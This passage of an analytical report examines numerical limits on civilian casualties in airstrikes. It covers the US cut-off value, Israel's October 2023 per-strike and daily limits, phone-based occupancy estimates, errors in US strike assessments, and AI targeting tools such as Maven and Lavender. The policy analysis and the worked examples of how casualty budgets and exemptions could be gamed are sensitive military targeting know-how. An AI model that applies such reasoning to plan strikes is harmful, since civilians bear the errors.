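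David Deptula, a retired general who helped plan the 1991 air campaign against Iraq, told Defense Daily that a value of zero went far beyond what the law requires and prolonged the war, which gave Islamic State more time to commit atrocities. A former senior military official told BuzzFeed News that when such a limit is announced, the enemy learns to keep a woman and a child in the car. Keeping the value secret largely avoids this problem, but it prevents legislators and the public from judging the number.

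### Why the Pentagon dropped the value

Few people outside the Pentagon noticed the removal of the cut-off value in 2018. In 2021 a Pentagon spokesman, Mike Howard, told Defense Daily that the department had not found such values "to be either effective or useful". The Pentagon also said that dropping them from the estimation method was one of the lessons of the campaign against Islamic State. The department did not explain what effect it had looked for, or publish data showing that the values had failed.

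Officers may have had something like Gersten's objection in mind. He argued that a fixed number cannot account for the confusion and time pressure of combat, and that commanders relied on proportionality anyway when the value hindered them. Garlasco, whose concern was protecting civilians, also saw little use in the threshold, because it was applied to unchecked estimates. He said the military did not compare its forecasts with actual deaths and had stopped the ground investigations in Afghanistan that might have allowed it to. His own team had used old census figures for Iraq in 2003.

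Woods agreed that nobody had shown the estimates to be accurate, and concluded that the values should have stayed. He said their removal would worry him less if commanders had a reliable way to learn from their errors. Garlasco has the stronger argument against relying on the exact number, since there may be 50 people where the estimate is 5. But a crude threshold can still bring a second person into the decision, who may question the estimate. A casualty budget cannot be defended in the same way, because it has to add the estimates together.

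### Civilian harm policy since the removal

Garlasco said that a wider practice, civilian harm mitigation, had replaced the cut-off value. It covers training, a team of specialists on the planning staff, casualty tracking, investigations, payments to victims and lessons for the next operation. As he described it, the practice does not send a strike to a higher authority when expected civilian casualties reach a set number. It was also far from complete in 2021. Congress had authorized $3 million a year for payments to victims and their families, but the Pentagon had paid nothing in 2020.

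The effort had begun in the first Trump administration. *The Pentagon is About to Make a Big Mistake* (Finkelstein, 2025) traces it to 2017, when Defense Secretary James Mattis ordered a review of civilian casualties and then a department-wide policy. Austin, who had taken Gersten's calls and was now Secretary, issued an action plan with 11 objectives in August 2022. Garlasco told The Intercept (2022) that the plan would give the US military its first department-wide standard on civilian harm. Congress set up a centre of expertise to support it. In December 2023 the Pentagon turned the plan into a 52-page instruction, according to Military Times' *Pentagon revamps how it prevents, handles collateral damage in strikes*. Reviews of the battle for Raqqa and of a 2019 strike in Baghuz, Syria, had both found that the department lacked written policies on preventing civilian harm.

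On 20 February 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced cuts of 8 per cent to programmes outside his priorities, especially "non-lethal" ones. Finkelstein reported that the plan and its centre were both marked for elimination. She quotes a critic who argued, on a blog of the Federalist Society, a conservative lawyers' group, that the plan went beyond what international law requires and restricted soldiers too much. Finkelstein, whose university centre had worked with the programme without payment, replied that studying civilian harm makes strikes more precise and wastes fewer munitions.

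Parts of the system remain. The Department of War (2026), as the Defense Department is now called, produced its annual report to Congress on civilian casualties in August 2026, with updates on operations in 2018 and 2023. The Joint Chiefs of Staff (2026) still list a casualty estimation worksheet in their August 2026 syllabus for collateral damage analysts, so the US military still trains people to estimate the number it once compared with the cut-off value.

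The 2018 change removed the casualty cut-off value from the collateral damage estimation method and from doctrine, but the number itself had always been set in the rules of engagement for a particular operation. A commander could presumably still set one there. It is not publicly known whether current rules of engagement contain such a limit.

### The proposal for a civilian stop rule

Brian Hudson proposed a different kind of limit in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule*, an opinion article published in July 2026. If there were credible evidence of grave civilian harm, the AI targeting system involved would be temporarily suspended from comparable missions. An independent body would review the data and the approvals, and the government would have to explain publicly what part the system had played. Hudson compares this to an "error budget" in software engineering. When a service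 fails more often than its operators have agreed to accept, they stop releasing new versions until they fix the problem.

The proposal responds to the strike on a girls' school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026. Iranian authorities have given death tolls ranging from 155 to more than 175. An initial US inquiry found that US forces were probably responsible, but by July the Pentagon had not published a final conclusion or disclosed what role AI played in the strike. Maven, a system that analyses intelligence to identify possible targets, supported almost all of the 13,500 US strikes in Iran. A defence bill in the House of Representatives would extend the Pentagon's AI policy to systems that influence targeting, but would not automatically suspend any system.

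The objections to earlier limits also apply here. Deptula's argument that limits give the enemy time applies with more force to a rule that could take away a system used for most of a campaign. Commanders might then use slower or less accurate methods and kill more civilians. A public trigger would also give an enemy a reason to place people near a target or fabricate evidence of a massacre, and Finkelstein expects future adversaries to use human shields and disinformation on a large scale. Someone would have to decide what counts as credible, grave and comparable during the fighting.

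These are good reasons to define the trigger narrowly and to let a senior official lift a suspension in an emergency. They are weaker as reasons for having no rule, because the alternative after Minab was four months of continued use without a public explanation. Hudson's rule also has an advantage over the cut-off value because it responds to actual deaths instead of a forecast. In the river valley, a drone might hit a house with 40 people inside after the checker had deducted only 4 from the budget, which would still show 16 remaining. A stop rule in the same order would ground the drones if someone found out about the deaths in time.

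### The cut-off value in machine-readable form

If the valley drones had flown in early 2016 with the cut-off value written into their orders, the orders would have needed a separate value and expiry time for each area and kind of target. If headquarters had lowered the value for a block of Ramadi from 10 to zero while a drone was out of contact, the drone would have kept applying 10 until the old permission expired. If headquarters had raised the value, the drone would have held back from strikes that its commander had already accepted.

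Referral to a superior would be harder to reproduce in a drone. Gersten could telephone Austin, and a drone with a working link could send its estimate to an officer and wait for a signed approval. For a drone without a link, the designers would have to decide whether it should fire anyway or hold fire. If it fired, the threshold would have no effect, and if it held fire, the threshold would become a hard limit, which the US value never was. The same problem would arise when a casualty budget ran out. If superiors granted every request for more, as Rumsfeld and Austin did, the limit of 20 would delay strikes but not prevent them.

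Strikes below the value pose a more basic difficulty, because the commander in 2016 was still supposed to judge whether 4 deaths were excessive for that target, even though the strike needed no higher approval. A checker that released the weapon because 4 is less than 5 would treat the number as conclusive, which Graham warns against, unless the order also required evidence that a person had made that judgement.

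## Israel's per-strike and daily casualty limits in October 2023

The closest reported precedent for a casualty budget comes from the first days of the war in Gaza. At 10:50 p.m. on 8 October 2023, the Israeli military command ordered that strikes on military targets in Gaza could together endanger up to 500 civilians each day. It removed the limit two days later. Published reports do not establish whether the limit ever stopped a strike.

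The order followed the attack of 7 October, in which gunmen led by Hamas, the armed group that governed Gaza, killed about 1,200 people in Israel and took some 250 hostages. The New York Times disclosed the limit in an investigation published on 26 December 2024. Airwars' *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians* describes the investigation, and *IDF changed rules of engagement shortly after October 7 attack, report claims*, from the Israeli news site Ynet, gives the times and figures.

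### The two orders

The first order came at 1 p.m. on 7 October, while Hamas fighters were still inside Israel. It let mid-ranking officers approve strikes on thousands of targets, including low-ranking fighters, and each strike was allowed to endanger up to 20 civilians. In earlier Gaza wars, officers had approved most strikes only when they expected no civilian casualties. They had sometimes accepted up to five, and rarely ten or more. A senior officer told the Times that the command believed Israel's existence was in danger and feared that Hezbollah would also invade from Lebanon. The command wanted thousands of strikes quickly, so it let lower-ranking officers approve them.

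A casualty estimate depends heavily on the precautions taken before a strike. In 2014 the Israeli military telephoned the neighbours of Shaldan al-Najjar, a commander of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and fired a warning shot at his roof before bombing his house. Everyone got out, including al-Najjar. On 10 October 2023 the military gave no warning before bombing a house he was visiting, and the strike killed him and 20 members of his extended family.

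The Times based its investigation on dozens of military documents and interviews with more than 100 soldiers and other people, over 25 of whom had been involved in approving strikes. Ynet names none of the Israeli officers, but the evidence for the daily limit is fairly strong because military sources explained its purpose to the newspaper instead of denying that it existed.

Ynet and GMA Network, which carried a news agency report, both describe the limit in terms of civilians put at risk. That could mean everyone in danger or only those whom planners expected to die, and the difference matters to anyone who wants to copy the limit. Under the US method, 20 people in a building at the outer edge of the hazard area count as 5 casualties. If the Israeli order counted all 20, its limit was stricter than a US limit with the same number.

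### What 500 a day allows

The daily limit of 500 would have allowed 25 strikes at the full per-strike limit of 20, 100 strikes with an estimate of 5 casualties each, or any number of strikes with an estimate of zero.

The actual pace was far higher than 25 targets a day. *‘A mass assassination factory’*, an investigation that +972 Magazine published with the news site Local Call in the war's second month, cites Israeli military figures of 2,687 targets bombed in the first five days, or about 537 a day. At that pace, the average estimate would have had to stay below 0.93 civilians per target (500 ÷ 537). Either most estimates were close to zero or the limit should have blocked many strikes. Low estimates are possible, since about half of the targets were high-rises and public buildings that the military had previously bombed only when they were empty. But residents told the magazine that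 the military had bombed some of these buildings with people inside. The five-day count also includes time before and after the limit was in force.

The order came 70 minutes before midnight on 8 October, so a programmer would have to settle whether "each day" meant a calendar day or any period of 24 hours. If it meant a calendar day, officers had a full allowance of 500 for those 70 minutes, another for 9 October and a third for 10 October. Strikes in the 48 hours after the order could then have put 1,500 civilians at risk. If it meant any period of 24 hours, the maximum was 1,000.

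A daily limit also resets each day. Over the 48 days from 7 October to the truce of late November, a limit of 500 deaths a day adds up to 24,000. Gaza's Hamas-run authorities reported 14,800 deaths in that period, including fighters, or about 308 a day. So if the military had kept the limit and its estimates had been accurate, the limit would have constrained strikes only on the worst days. Such days did occur after the command removed the limit. Ynet reports that the authorities often announced more than 500 deaths in a day, although some of the dead were fighters or people killed earlier.

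The river valley budget of 20 casualties is a single total for both days of the mission. An order that allowed 10 casualties a day would have the same total, but any unused allowance would expire at midnight, which would give the commander a reason to use it before then.

### Precaution or quota

Military sources told the Times that the daily limit was a precaution to hold down the number of strikes. Michael Schmitt, a law professor at the US Military Academy at West Point, saw a danger that mid-level officers would read the limit as a daily quota of permitted civilian deaths.

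Nothing published shows that officers treated an unused allowance as a reason to look for more targets, and the limit lasted only two days. But there was pressure to keep up the pace of attacks, and officers under that kind of pressure could easily have treated it that way. An unnamed intelligence source told +972 Magazine in 2024 that he had once added about 1,200 people to a tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen. Another source said in an earlier +972 article that superiors judged his unit by how many targets it produced.

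Ynet's account does not identify who kept the daily total, and it does not describe a strike that the limit prevented or a request to raise it. The command removed the limit, and officers could then approve as many strikes as they considered lawful.

Keeping an accurate total would have been difficult. At 537 targets a day, a new one came up every two to three minutes, and the first order had given many officers the authority to approve strikes. Suppose two officers see that strikes have used 480 of the 500, and each approves a strike with an estimate of 20. Each decision is within the limit on its own, but together they bring the total to 520. To prevent this, a central office would have to reserve the 20 for the first officer before the second could act, or the command would have to divide the 500 among its units in advance. The eight drones in the valley would face the same choice whenever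 they lost contact with one another.

### Limits by rank of target

Most of the detail about limits for single strikes comes from unnamed intelligence sources who spoke to +972 Magazine, seven for its first investigation and six for its second, published in April 2024. They say that one program, the Gospel, recommends buildings to bomb, and another, Lavender, marks people as suspected members of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. The military rejects this description of Lavender.

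Five of the sources said that the target file for a private home contained the number of civilians a strike would probably kill. A general directive then determined which targets officers could strike. Under "Collateral Damage 5", they could strike any target with a figure of five or less. A security official who had worked on earlier operations said that in his time a house marked 5 would have been approved only if a senior commander lived there, and not always then. If both accounts are right, a figure that had once prompted discussion was now enough to permit a strike. Graham's objection to applying a cut-off value presumptively fits that change.

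| Target and period | Civilians the military would reportedly accept | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Junior fighter, first weeks | Up to 20 | Ynet; one unnamed source in +972 Magazine |
| Junior fighter, first weeks | Up to 15 | One unnamed source in +972 Magazine |
| Junior fighter, after about a week | 5, then more again | One unnamed source in +972 Magazine |
| Low-priority target, from November 2023 | Half the earlier number | Ynet |
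| Brigade commander Ayman Nofal, 17 October | About 300 | One unnamed source in +972 Magazine |
| Battalion commander Wisam Farhat, 2 December | More than 100 | One unnamed source in +972 Magazine |

The sources give slightly different figures for junior fighters, perhaps because they worked in different units or because the limit changed often, as one of them said. He recalled that the drop to five made attacks very difficult because officers could not bomb a house while the whole family was at home. This is the only reported case in which a numerical limit clearly restrained strikes, and the limit soon rose again.

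Another source said the military calculated how many civilian deaths it would accept for a battalion commander and how many for a brigade commander. Unlike a daily total, such a scale takes some account of military advantage. The strike on Nofal alone would have used three-fifths of the daily limit of 500, but the command had removed that limit a week earlier, so nobody had to decide whether striking him was worth giving up other strikes that day.

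### Estimating how many people are in a house

To apply a limit of 20, the military had to estimate how many people were in a building, and it reportedly relied on mobile phones for much of this. Human Rights Watch (2024) describes a system that divided Gaza into 620 blocks and coloured each one according to how many of its residents had left. The system tracked more than a million phones, mainly by the towers they connected to. Officers told journalists that it influenced where they attacked and which weapons they used. Ynet reports that officers often estimated the danger to civilians from phone activity across a wide area instead of watching the particular building, as they had in earlier operations.

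The published accounts describe the data better than the formula. A calculation that fits them has three steps:

1. Look up how many people lived in the house before the war.
2. Compare the number of phones now active in the block with the number before the war, and treat the result as the share of residents who have stayed.
3. Multiply the two.

Suppose 4,000 people lived in a block of 400 houses, with 10 in each, and owned 1,800 phones before the war. The towers now detect 360 phones, or 20 per cent, so the estimate for every house is 10 × 0.2 = 2 people. But 360 of the houses are empty, and the 800 people who stayed are in the other 40, with 20 in each. The estimated total of 800 for the block is correct, but the estimate for every house is wrong.

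| House (invented figures) | Residents before the war | Phones still active in the block | Estimate | People inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The family has left | 10 | 20% | 2 | 0 |
| Relatives have moved in | 10 | 20% | 2 | 20 |
| Relatives have moved in, and half the remaining phones are dead | 10 | 10% | 1 | 20 |
| A house in an area that has taken in refugees | 10 | 150% | 15 | 40 |

The military looked for houses with someone at home, so these errors would not cancel out as they would if it bombed houses at random. According to +972 Magazine's sources, a program called "Where's Daddy?" alerted officers when a marked man entered his family house. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the military used a tool that does this. A house where the father has just come home is much more likely to be one of the 40 full ones. In the invented block, ten strikes on full houses would count as 20 civilians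 against a budget, though 200 people would be inside. A daily limit of 500 would allow 250 such strikes, on houses holding 5,000 people.

The real data had other weaknesses. Gaza had 1,041,198 active phone subscriptions before the war and about 2.3 million people, so one dead phone could leave two or more people uncounted. Israel had cut the power lines, Gaza's only power station had run out of fuel, and bombing had damaged the phone network. In May 2024 Human Rights Watch found what looked like data from the system in the source code of an Israeli military website. The population figures matched a census about ten years old. The data also included the cumulative number of attacks in each block, the closest thing to a running total that anyone has published, though it counted attacks rather than casualties. Human Rights Watch could not confirm where the data came from or how the military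 used it.

Unnamed sources also disagree about how carefully the army counted the people in targeted homes. One told +972 Magazine in 2023 that the army knew "exactly how much collateral damage there is in every home". Another, in the 2024 article, said that in the first week "you didn't really count people" because nobody could tell whether they were at home. Both accounts may be true if the files listed how many people lived in each home but officers did not check who was inside on the night of the strike. Fortune (2024), summarizing the magazine's findings, notes that some systems often got the number of people in a building wrong.

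The daily limit of 500 applied on two days in the first week. The military did not tell the residents of northern Gaza to leave until 13 October, and reports of the block map appeared on 16 October. The estimates counted towards the limit were therefore probably not based on a calculation of who had left. If officers were not counting people at all, the daily total could not have been reliable.

The count also leaves out civilians mistaken for fighters. *Israel's Use of AI-DSS and Facial Recognition Technology*, a Lieber Institute post by the legal scholar Emelie Andersin, cites press reports that Lavender misidentified one person in ten. If so, 100 strikes on people it had marked would kill about ten civilians whom the military had recorded as fighters.

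### The Israeli military's replies

The military confirmed to the Times that it had changed its rules for approving strikes after 7 October, and said its methods had consistently followed the law. It called the conditions unprecedented, citing the scale of the attack, Hamas's use of civilians as shields and the tunnel network. Israeli officials also cite evacuation orders, leaflets and warnings on social media. Several of +972 Magazine's sources agreed that Hamas endangers civilians by operating among them.

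In a statement to The Guardian about the reports on Lavender, the Israeli military (IDF) denied using artificial intelligence to identify fighters or predict who is one. It said that what the newspaper had called a system was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people the military could attack, and that analysts had to verify each target independently. It also said that its procedures required officers to assess the military advantage and expected collateral damage of each strike individually, using several methods and sources, and not "categorically". The military added that most of its munitions were precision-guided, and it rejected outright the claim that it had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes. The version in The Guardian's *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024) has an additional opening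 line that calls some of the claims baseless and attributes others to a misunderstanding of the law and of military directives.

The military also told The Washington Post, in a statement the NZ Herald reprinted, that its software tools had "minimised collateral damage" and made a human-led process more accurate. An intelligence official said that an officer had to sign off on every recommendation.

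Much of this is compatible with a numerical ceiling, since an officer can assess each strike individually and still be forbidden to approve one with an estimate above 20. The two accounts conflict over strikes below the ceiling. +972 Magazine's sources said that officers applied the number to all suspected junior fighters without weighing each case, while the military says that its procedures required officers to weigh each one. Both could be accurate if officers ignored the procedures. The target files and approval records would help settle the question, but the military has not published them.

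The statement also said that proportionality is "naturally not" judged by a strike's results, since commanders must judge it by what they know beforehand. That is the right test of an officer's decision, but a budget still needs the results. Correcting a strike's casualty count from 2 to 20 leaves less of the budget for the next strike without accusing anyone of a crime. The military said that it examines exceptional incidents, but the Times found that it had failed to investigate strikes thoroughly, so most counts would probably have stayed unchanged.

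### Legal views and comparisons with US practice

*Assessing Israel’s Approach to Proportionality in the Conduct of Hostilities in Gaza* (Lattimer, 2023) appeared more than a year before the Times published Israel's limits. Judging from a strike on the Jabalia refugee camp, Lattimer concluded that Israel's tolerance for civilian casualties was several times greater than that of the United States in its war against Islamic State. He also noted that some experts would not call any particular attack lawful or unlawful without an investigation on the ground.

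The reported figures support the comparison for low-ranking targets. Gersten had to telephone the head of Central Command to get a limit of 15 for one operation, while Israeli mid-ranking officers could reportedly approve 20 on their own. That is below the US cut-off of 30 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, but Garlasco was describing a strike on Saddam Hussein, whereas the Israeli limit applied to the family homes of junior fighters. It is harder to find an equivalent for the strikes that officers expected to endanger more than 100 civilians, which the Times said crossed "an extraordinary threshold for a modern Western military".

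Airwars' *Patterns of harm analysis* reports Israel's claim that the overall harm to civilians in Gaza is broadly in line with other recent wars, and even compares well with the US-led bombing of Islamic State. This claim is about the harm that resulted, so whether it is true doesn't settle whether Israel's limits were higher. Airwars has recorded 136 strikes in Gaza that each killed at least 15 people. Together they killed at least 2,040, more than the limit of 500 a day would have allowed over four days.

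Andersin's objection applies whatever the number was. She argues that proportionality requires a human judgement about a particular situation, and that a commander who sees a statistical score may give it too much weight and stop questioning it. Her conclusions about Israel depend on the press reports being correct. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence institute RUSI, says the evidence suggests that the military used these tools more for speed than for accuracy.

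### Gaza, Lebanon and Iran since then

Later reporting has added more about strikes on commanders than about daily totals. +972 Magazine's *Bomb the area, gas the tunnels* draws on interviews that the magazine and Local Call conducted with 15 officials from Israeli military intelligence and the Shin Bet security service. The officials said the military had authorized "triple-digit numbers" of civilian deaths in strikes on senior Hamas commanders whose exact position in the tunnels it did not know. They also said it had coordinated closely with US officials in real time about the expected casualties. If that is right, US officials saw some of the estimates before the strikes, and their records could one day allow a comparison with the actual deaths.

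Airwars found that Israel's first strikes in the later Lebanon campaign matched the pace and intensity of those in Gaza, and warned that this way of fighting might become normal. Similar intensity does not prove that the same limits applied. As of October 2026, no Israeli order setting a daily total for Lebanon or Iran appears to be public, and there is no sign that the command ever brought back the limit of 500 in Gaza.

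## US strikes whose estimates were wrong or were never made

A casualty budget adds up forecasts, so it can limit deaths only if the forecasts are roughly right. No public study appears to have compared estimated with actual civilian deaths, strike by strike, for a sample of US strikes. In 2018 Larry Lewis, an analyst at the research organization CNA, and a co-author wrote that nobody had calibrated the US estimation method against real-world results. According to Defense Daily, a Joint Staff study had called for such a check in 2010. Lewis and his co-author noted that the check might also reveal overestimates, which could allow commanders to strike targets they now avoid.

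The existing evidence mostly compares deaths on the ground with deaths that the military acknowledged, but it also provides some information about the estimates. The US cut-off value for most Islamic State targets was zero until late 2016, so most strikes before then probably had an estimate of zero, which was too low if the strike killed any civilians.

### A survey of 103 bomb sites in Iraq

For *The Uncounted*, Khan and Gopal (2017) investigated every airstrike they could identify from the period of Islamic State rule in three areas of northern Iraq: a small town, a suburb and a crowded district of eastern Mosul. These areas contained 103 strike sites. The two journalists included strikes that had killed nobody so that they could calculate a rate. They went from house to house, interviewed hundreds of witnesses, searched the rubble for bomb fragments and signs of fighters, and compared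 satellite images from before and after the strikes. They also checked each reported death with local officials, security forces or health workers.

About one in five strikes in the survey had killed a civilian. That was 31 times the rate acknowledged by the US-led coalition, which had reported civilian deaths in 89 of more than 14,000 strikes in Iraq, or one in 157. Khan told Airwars that the coalition had acknowledged none of the 75 deaths in the sample.

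The Iraqi air force had carried out some of the 103 strikes. US Air Force analysts compared the strikes' coordinates with the coalition's log and classed a strike as probably the coalition's if the log listed a coalition strike within 50 metres.

| Strikes included | Number | Strikes that killed civilians | Minimum deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 50 metres of a logged coalition strike | 30 | 6 (20%) | 21 |
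| Within 600 metres of a logged coalition strike | 65 | 15 (23%) | 54 |

If the 30 strikes were a random sample, the true rate could plausibly be from about 10 to 37 per cent. Even the low end is about fifteen times the official rate. But the sample was not random, and the rate varied from place to place. In the centre of the suburb of Qaiyara, 13 of 40 strikes killed civilians, so the rate in the other two areas was roughly one in eight. Khan recalled in WNYC Studios' *Military Documents Show U.S. Airstrikes Have Led to Thousands of Civilian Deaths* that five of the ten strikes she visited on her first trip had caused civilian casualties.

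Khan and Gopal think their figure is more likely to be too low than too high. They left out western Mosul, where the fighting was heaviest, and all strikes after December 2016, when more commanders gained the authority to call them in. The coalition also had unusually good informants in the area they studied. Their figure could be too high if some witnesses did not know, or did not admit, that a neighbour was a fighter.

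General Townsend, the coalition's former commander, argued in September 2017 that its critics often relied on little information and could not match its detailed assessments. That objection was reasonable for counts compiled from a distance, but it is much weaker against a survey of the sites themselves. Lieutenant General Harrigian, who commanded the air forces, told the two journalists that finding the truth would require both looking from the air and talking to people on the ground.

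### The Pentagon's own assessments and the RAND review

In December 2021 The New York Times published Khan's analysis of more than 1,300 Pentagon assessments of reported civilian casualties in Iraq and Syria between 2014 and early 2018. She had obtained them through freedom-of-information requests and lawsuits. The military had judged 216 of the reports credible, usually after reviewing video and records without visiting the site. Khan then visited many of the sites and found that mistaken identity and a failure to notice civilians explained more of the harm than the military had acknowledged in its assessments.

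These files contain only strikes that somebody reported, so they cannot give a rate for all strikes. They are better evidence of how errors happen. A spokesman for US Central Command replied that mistakes occur even with the best technology, and that the military investigates credible cases and tries to learn from them.

Congress had meanwhile ordered an independent review of the Pentagon's policies, which the research organization RAND carried out. McNerney, Tarini and colleagues (2022), in *U.S. Department of Defense Civilian Casualty Policies and Procedures*, drew on military assessments, investigations and strike data, and on interviews with more than 80 officials, planners and staff of aid and advocacy groups. They found that the military was strongly committed to the law of war, but that civilian harm is inherently hard to detect in air campaigns, especially after strikes on buildings.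 They also found that officials often rejected reports of civilian harm as not credible without asking outside sources for more information.

McNerney and colleagues also cite a Joint Staff finding that outside reports, from sources such as journalists, aid groups and residents, accounted for 58 per cent of the civilian casualties the Pentagon identified from 2015 to 2017. Much of the information needed to correct a budget therefore seems to come from people outside the military, who are unlikely to supply it during a two-day mission. The figure excludes casualties that both the military and outside sources missed.

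### Which errors a better casualty model would fix

For about half of the deadly strikes they surveyed, Khan and Gopal could find no Islamic State target nearby. In about a third, civilians died because they were close to a real target. Casualty models are designed for the second case, since they predict how a weapon will affect people around its target.

| Source of error | Case | Would a better casualty model fix it? |
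|---|---|---|
| Wrong target | Two family houses in Mosul, 2015: 4 dead | No, because it would treat the people inside as fighters |
| People not seen | A building in Mosul, March 2017: more than 100 dead | Partly, if it assumed a typical number of occupants when nobody had looked |
| Structural collapse | A house in Qaiyara: 2 children dead after a staircase fell on them | Largely, if analysts knew how the house was built and the bomb landed where they planned |
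| Secondary explosion | The same Mosul building, March 2017 | Partly, since it could include only a probability of hidden explosives |
| Stale information | A house near the Qaiyara rail yard: 5 dead | No, because somebody has to look again |

The houses in Mosul belonged to Basim Razzo and his brother. Coalition aircraft bombed the houses in September 2015, killing Razzo's brother, wife, daughter and nephew. An intelligence source had described the houses as an Islamic State command centre, apparently confusing them with a building next door that the group had occupied briefly and then abandoned. A drone filmed the property for 95 minutes, in short periods over three days. Analysts saw men opening a gate and no women or children outdoors, and took both as consistent with a headquarters. But women rarely went out under Islamic State, and most of the filming took place in the afternoon heat.

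In the rail yard case, a local informant saw a mortar under some trees and sent its coordinates, but Islamic State had moved the mortar by the time the coalition acted. An expiry time on the report might have prevented the strike, but a more accurate model of blast damage would not have.

The deaths of March 2017 followed an attack on two snipers in western Mosul, in which an aircraft dropped a 558-pound bomb with a delayed fuze on their building. According to the Pentagon, the bomb set off explosives that Islamic State had planted there. Bad weather had prevented video surveillance for two days, and earlier observation had suggested that few civilians were inside. Planners made no informal estimate just before the strike because the snipers threatened Iraqi troops within 65 metres. Matthew Isler, the Air Force general who investigated, concluded that the commander would not have approved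 the strike had he known how many people were there. John Emery, who has written about the ethics of such estimates, told Defense Daily that the military had been negligent and had assumed away a danger it should have foreseen.

If the valley drones' checker treated a missing estimate as zero, a strike like this one would use none of the budget. To prevent this, the checker would have to refuse any strike without an estimate or count it at a high default figure. Both rules would hinder a force trying to rescue troops under fire, when commanders most want an exception.

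### Talon Anvil and the self-defence exception

In December 2021 The New York Times described Talon Anvil, a small, secret US strike cell that operated against Islamic State in Syria from 2014 to 2019. Current and former officials told the newspaper that the cell had launched tens of thousands of bombs and missiles and repeatedly killed civilians while sidestepping safeguards. Planned strikes normally required target vetting, surveillance and a collateral damage estimate, but a strike to protect US or allied forces from an imminent threat could go ahead with far fewer checks.

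An Air Force officer who reviewed strikes by the task force that ran Talon Anvil told the Times that by late 2018 about 80 per cent of them were labelled self-defence. Some officials said that members of the cell had pointed drone cameras away from targets shortly before impact, which left no video of who was there.

Several current and former senior special operations officers denied that reckless strikes were widespread, and Central Command declined to comment. In 2022 a Pentagon review of a 2019 strike by the same task force at Baghuz found no violation of the law of war or the rules of engagement. Islamic State was attacking US partners on the ground, so many of the self-defence claims may have been sound. The allegations rest largely on unnamed officials, and outsiders cannot check the self-defence claims strike by strike.

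If an order exempts self-defence from the casualty budget, strikes made under that exemption don't count against it. Suppose 80 per cent of strikes in the valley qualify, and every strike has a true expected toll of 4. By the time the drones have used up the budget of 20 on five ordinary strikes, they will also have carried out about twenty exempt ones. The total expected toll is then about 100, of which only 20 counts against the budget. This can happen even if every casualty estimate is honest, because the self-defence label alone determines whether a strike counts.

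The exemption also becomes more useful as the budget runs out. An order could permit self-defence strikes at any time but still count them against the budget, even if they exceeded it. Once the budget was used up, the order would block all other strikes. If a self-defence strike had no estimate, commanders would have to produce one afterwards from any surviving camera footage.

### How the military counts deaths afterwards

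After a strike, US forces carry out a combat assessment to determine whether the weapon hit the target, how much damage it did and whether they should attack again. Finding out whether civilians died is a further task. The rules for that task include a July 2024 Joint Chiefs instruction on civilian harm, which Department of War (2026) lists among the current guidance.

Officers at the coalition's air headquarters in Qatar described to Khan and Gopal how strikes are checked for civilian casualties. Aircrew and other staff first review the footage for signs of civilians. If they see any, or if an outside report arrives, staff open an assessment. For an outside report, they look for a matching strike in the log. They then review imagery and speak to the people who took part in the mission. In its annual report for 2024, the Department of Defense counted only casualties that it concluded had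 "more likely than not" occurred. McNerney and colleagues found that the standard in practice was higher than advertised.

Deaths can be missed at each stage. A camera overhead cannot show people under a roof before a strike or under rubble after it. The strike log may also be incomplete. The coalition told Khan and Gopal that its nearest recorded strike was 600 metres from Qaiyara's water plant, although its own video showed a direct hit on the plant. The coalition also found "insufficient evidence" of harm after the bombing of an electrical substation in Mosul, where the two journalists established that at least 18 civilians had died. Videos of children wounded in that attack were on YouTube.

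The Razzo case got through most of these stages. An internal assessment found the report credible 40 days after the strike, but the coalition left the four deaths out of its public total for more than a year because of what a spokesman called "an administrative oversight". When investigators later asked for the drone footage, an equipment error had destroyed it.

Reconciling a budget after each strike would depend on this kind of evidence. If analysts estimated zero casualties because the video showed nobody in a house, the same video will probably show no civilian deaths afterwards, so the estimate will look correct even if the strike killed civilians.

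Correcting the total in both directions could be worse than not correcting it. Suppose every strike is charged 4 and kills 4 civilians, but assessors detect the deaths in only one strike out of four. If the checker refunds the charge whenever assessors find no deaths, the drones keep striking until assessors have confirmed deaths at five strikes, which takes an average of 20 strikes and kills an average of 80 people. Without refunds, the mission would have ended after five strikes and 20 deaths. A safer rule would add newly discovered deaths to the total immediately, but refund a charge only after somebody had checked on the ground.

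McNerney and colleagues recommended better data tools, a range of casualty figures instead of a single figure, and assessments of the cumulative effect of targeting decisions. The DoW Inspector General (2026), the Department of War's internal watchdog, found that parts of the department had since stopped funding the shared data platform for civilian harm and had lost or reassigned many of their civilian-harm specialists.

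### Yemen and the school in Minab

On 28 April 2025, during a US bombing campaign against the Houthi movement in Yemen, a strike hit a detention centre for migrants in Saada. Houthi authorities reported at least 68 deaths. The prison compound was publicly known because the Saudi-led coalition had bombed it in 2022, killing dozens of detainees.

A wider analysis by Arab Reporters for Investigative Journalism covered 884 US and coalition operations in four countries from 2007 to May 2025. It used the lowest documented figures and excluded disputed incidents. Axadle's *US Airstrikes in Yemen, Syria, Iraq and Somalia* gives the Yemen total as 991 civilians killed or wounded. Night strikes caused the largest share of civilian casualties across the four countries. Wes Bryant, a former Pentagon official who worked on protecting civilians, explained that a suspect is easier to find at home at night,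 when his family is there too. Under the US estimation method, waiting for night can lower the casualty estimate for a strike on a workshop, but it raises the estimate for a strike on a suspect's home.

In the February 2026 strike on the girls' school in Minab, Iran, the error seems to have come before any casualty estimate. A wall had separated the school from the neighbouring military compound for years. The Albanian news report *Sistemet e inteligjencës artificiale do të godisnin shkollat, mjekët ndihmës dhe civilët*, from Albeu, cites Bloomberg's finding that outdated intelligence and overreliance on the Maven targeting system contributed to the strike. If analysts believed the school was a military building, even an accurate count of the civilians around it would have left out the children inside.

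Newer pictures might not have been enough. The testing company Vals AI gave current AI models satellite images of the site from 2024 and 2025, one of which showed a playground with children. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 marked the school as a military target in 69 per cent of the standard tests. According to Actualno's Bulgarian report *Цивилни, линейки и училища са военни цели*, Anthropic replied that the test concerned image recognition, not a real operation, and that today's most advanced AI is not reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons. The experiment is a reason not to let the drones' own software decide which buildings are military, though it does not explain the strike.

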